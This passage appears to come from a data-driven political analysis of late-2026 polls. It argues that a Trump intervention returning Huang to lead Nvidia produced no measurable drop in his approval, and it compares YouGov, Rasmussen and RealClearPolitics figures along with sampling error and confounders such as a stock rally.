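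But the gap does not measure how many supporters Trump lost. The half of his supporters who would not endorse the intervention had told YouGov earlier in the same interview that they approved of him as president, even though they had had at least four days to change their minds. Most of the 60% who disapproved of the intervention were probably also among the 60% who disapproved of his presidency, so he did not have their votes to lose.

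The 60% disapproval figure also doesn't measure how much people care. A Republican who thought rescuing Huang was foolish but soon forgot about it would count the same as one who didn't vote in 2028 because of it.

Pollsters could better estimate the effect on Trump's support by questioning the same people before and after an event, or by reminding a random half of the sample about Huang before asking everyone about Trump's performance, then comparing the two halves. The Economist survey did neither. YouGov's list of tables suggests that people rated Trump long before they reached the questions about Nvidia's board, although they had rated Huang, among several others, just before rating Trump. Their ratings of Trump were therefore mostly unprompted, which is another reason to take them seriously when they show no damage.

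Rasmussen's figures also make the gap look less certain. Its net result of minus 16 for the intervention was better than Trump's average net approval at the time, around minus 21. This comparison may favor the intervention, because Rasmussen's respondents might also have rated Trump above that average. But if Rasmussen asked the fairer question, the intervention was about as unpopular as Trump himself, and there is little gap to explain.

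### Trump's approval before and after 23 November

If the intervention cost Trump many supporters, his approval should have fallen once people heard about it. It did not visibly do so.

| Measure | Date | Approve | Disapprove | Net approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClearPolitics average | 5 November | 39.1% | 59.1% | −20.0 |
| RealClearPolitics average | About 24 November | – | – | −21.7 |
| RealClearPolitics average | 1 December | 38.1% | 59.5% | −21.4 |
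| Economist/YouGov | 20–23 November | 33% | 63% | −30 |
| Economist/YouGov | 27–30 November | 37% | 60% | −23 |

Stanton reports that Trump's net approval in the average of recent polls on the website RealClearPolitics fell by 1.7 points between the midterms and the day after Huang's return, then recovered by 0.3. Movements of a few tenths mean nothing, since the average shifts that much whenever one pollster's survey replaces another's. The average also reacts slowly, because on 1 December it would still have included some interviews from before the reinstatement.

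The Economist surveys moved more, and in Trump's favour. The 33% figure, reported in Political Wire's *Trump Approval at 33%* (2026), came from his worst survey yet. YouGov's *Trump's net approval hits a new low* (2026) describes that result as part of a long decline and adds that a quarter of his 2024 voters did not approve of his job performance. A week later his net approval was 7 points higher.

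That rise is just within the margin of error, which is nearly 8 points for a change in net approval if the earlier survey was about as large as the later one. The two figures also may not cover the same people. YouGov publishes results for both registered voters and all citizens, and if the two news reports used different groups, part of the rise would come from that difference. The mismatch would also slightly exaggerate the gap between Trump's overall rating and his rating on the intervention.

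The timing of the earlier survey also makes it an imperfect baseline. Interviews began on 20 November, the day Trump told Huang to apologise and return to Nvidia, which was also the stock market's worst day of the month. They ended on the day of the reinstatement. Hardly any respondents can have been reacting to Huang's return, but some may have been reacting to the campaign for it or to losses in their retirement accounts.

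The same survey, reported in YouGov's *Trump approval, summit in China, outages, measles, Grand Theft Auto, Thanksgiving* (2026), also asked about outages, measles, and Trump's meeting with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, which divided Americans. Prices, tariffs and the Iran war had been lowering Trump's approval all year. CNN's data analyst Harry Enten, whom Stanton quotes, traces the decline to the tariffs announced in April 2025, although the RealClearPolitics average had turned negative almost three weeks before that.

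The stock market is the most troublesome of these other influences because the intervention helped move it. The later survey began at the end of Wall Street's best week in a year and a half. If Huang's return annoyed some voters and the rally pleased others, the two effects could have cancelled out, leaving Trump's approval flat even though the intervention had lost him some support. In that case, he may have missed a rise in approval that he would otherwise have had. The polls cannot separate the effect of Huang's return from that of the rally.

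The polls can rule out a collapse in Trump's approval. A sudden loss of 5 points would have lowered his net rating by up to 10, and both the polling average and the Economist surveys would very probably have shown it. Sampling error could easily have hidden a loss of 1 point. Rasmussen Reports also recorded a new low for Trump in November, but its figure covers the whole month, most of which came before Huang's return.

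Trump may have had few supporters left who were likely to abandon him over the management of a chip company. His net approval in the polling average was plus 6.2 a week after his inauguration in January 2025, and it fell about 26 points before Alice Huang was known outside Washington. His remaining supporters had stayed with him through the tariffs, the war and a historic midterm defeat. George W. Bush was at minus 21 at the same point in his second term, also just after losing Congress, which suggests that even a very unpopular president keeps a base of this size.

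Democrats in Congress became more popular among Democrats and independents in the late-November survey, according to YouGov's *Democrats in Congress become less unpopular, Nvidia reinstatement is panned, and more* (2026). The obvious explanation is their election victory, since parties tend to become more popular with their own voters after winning, and they had promised to investigate much more than Nvidia.
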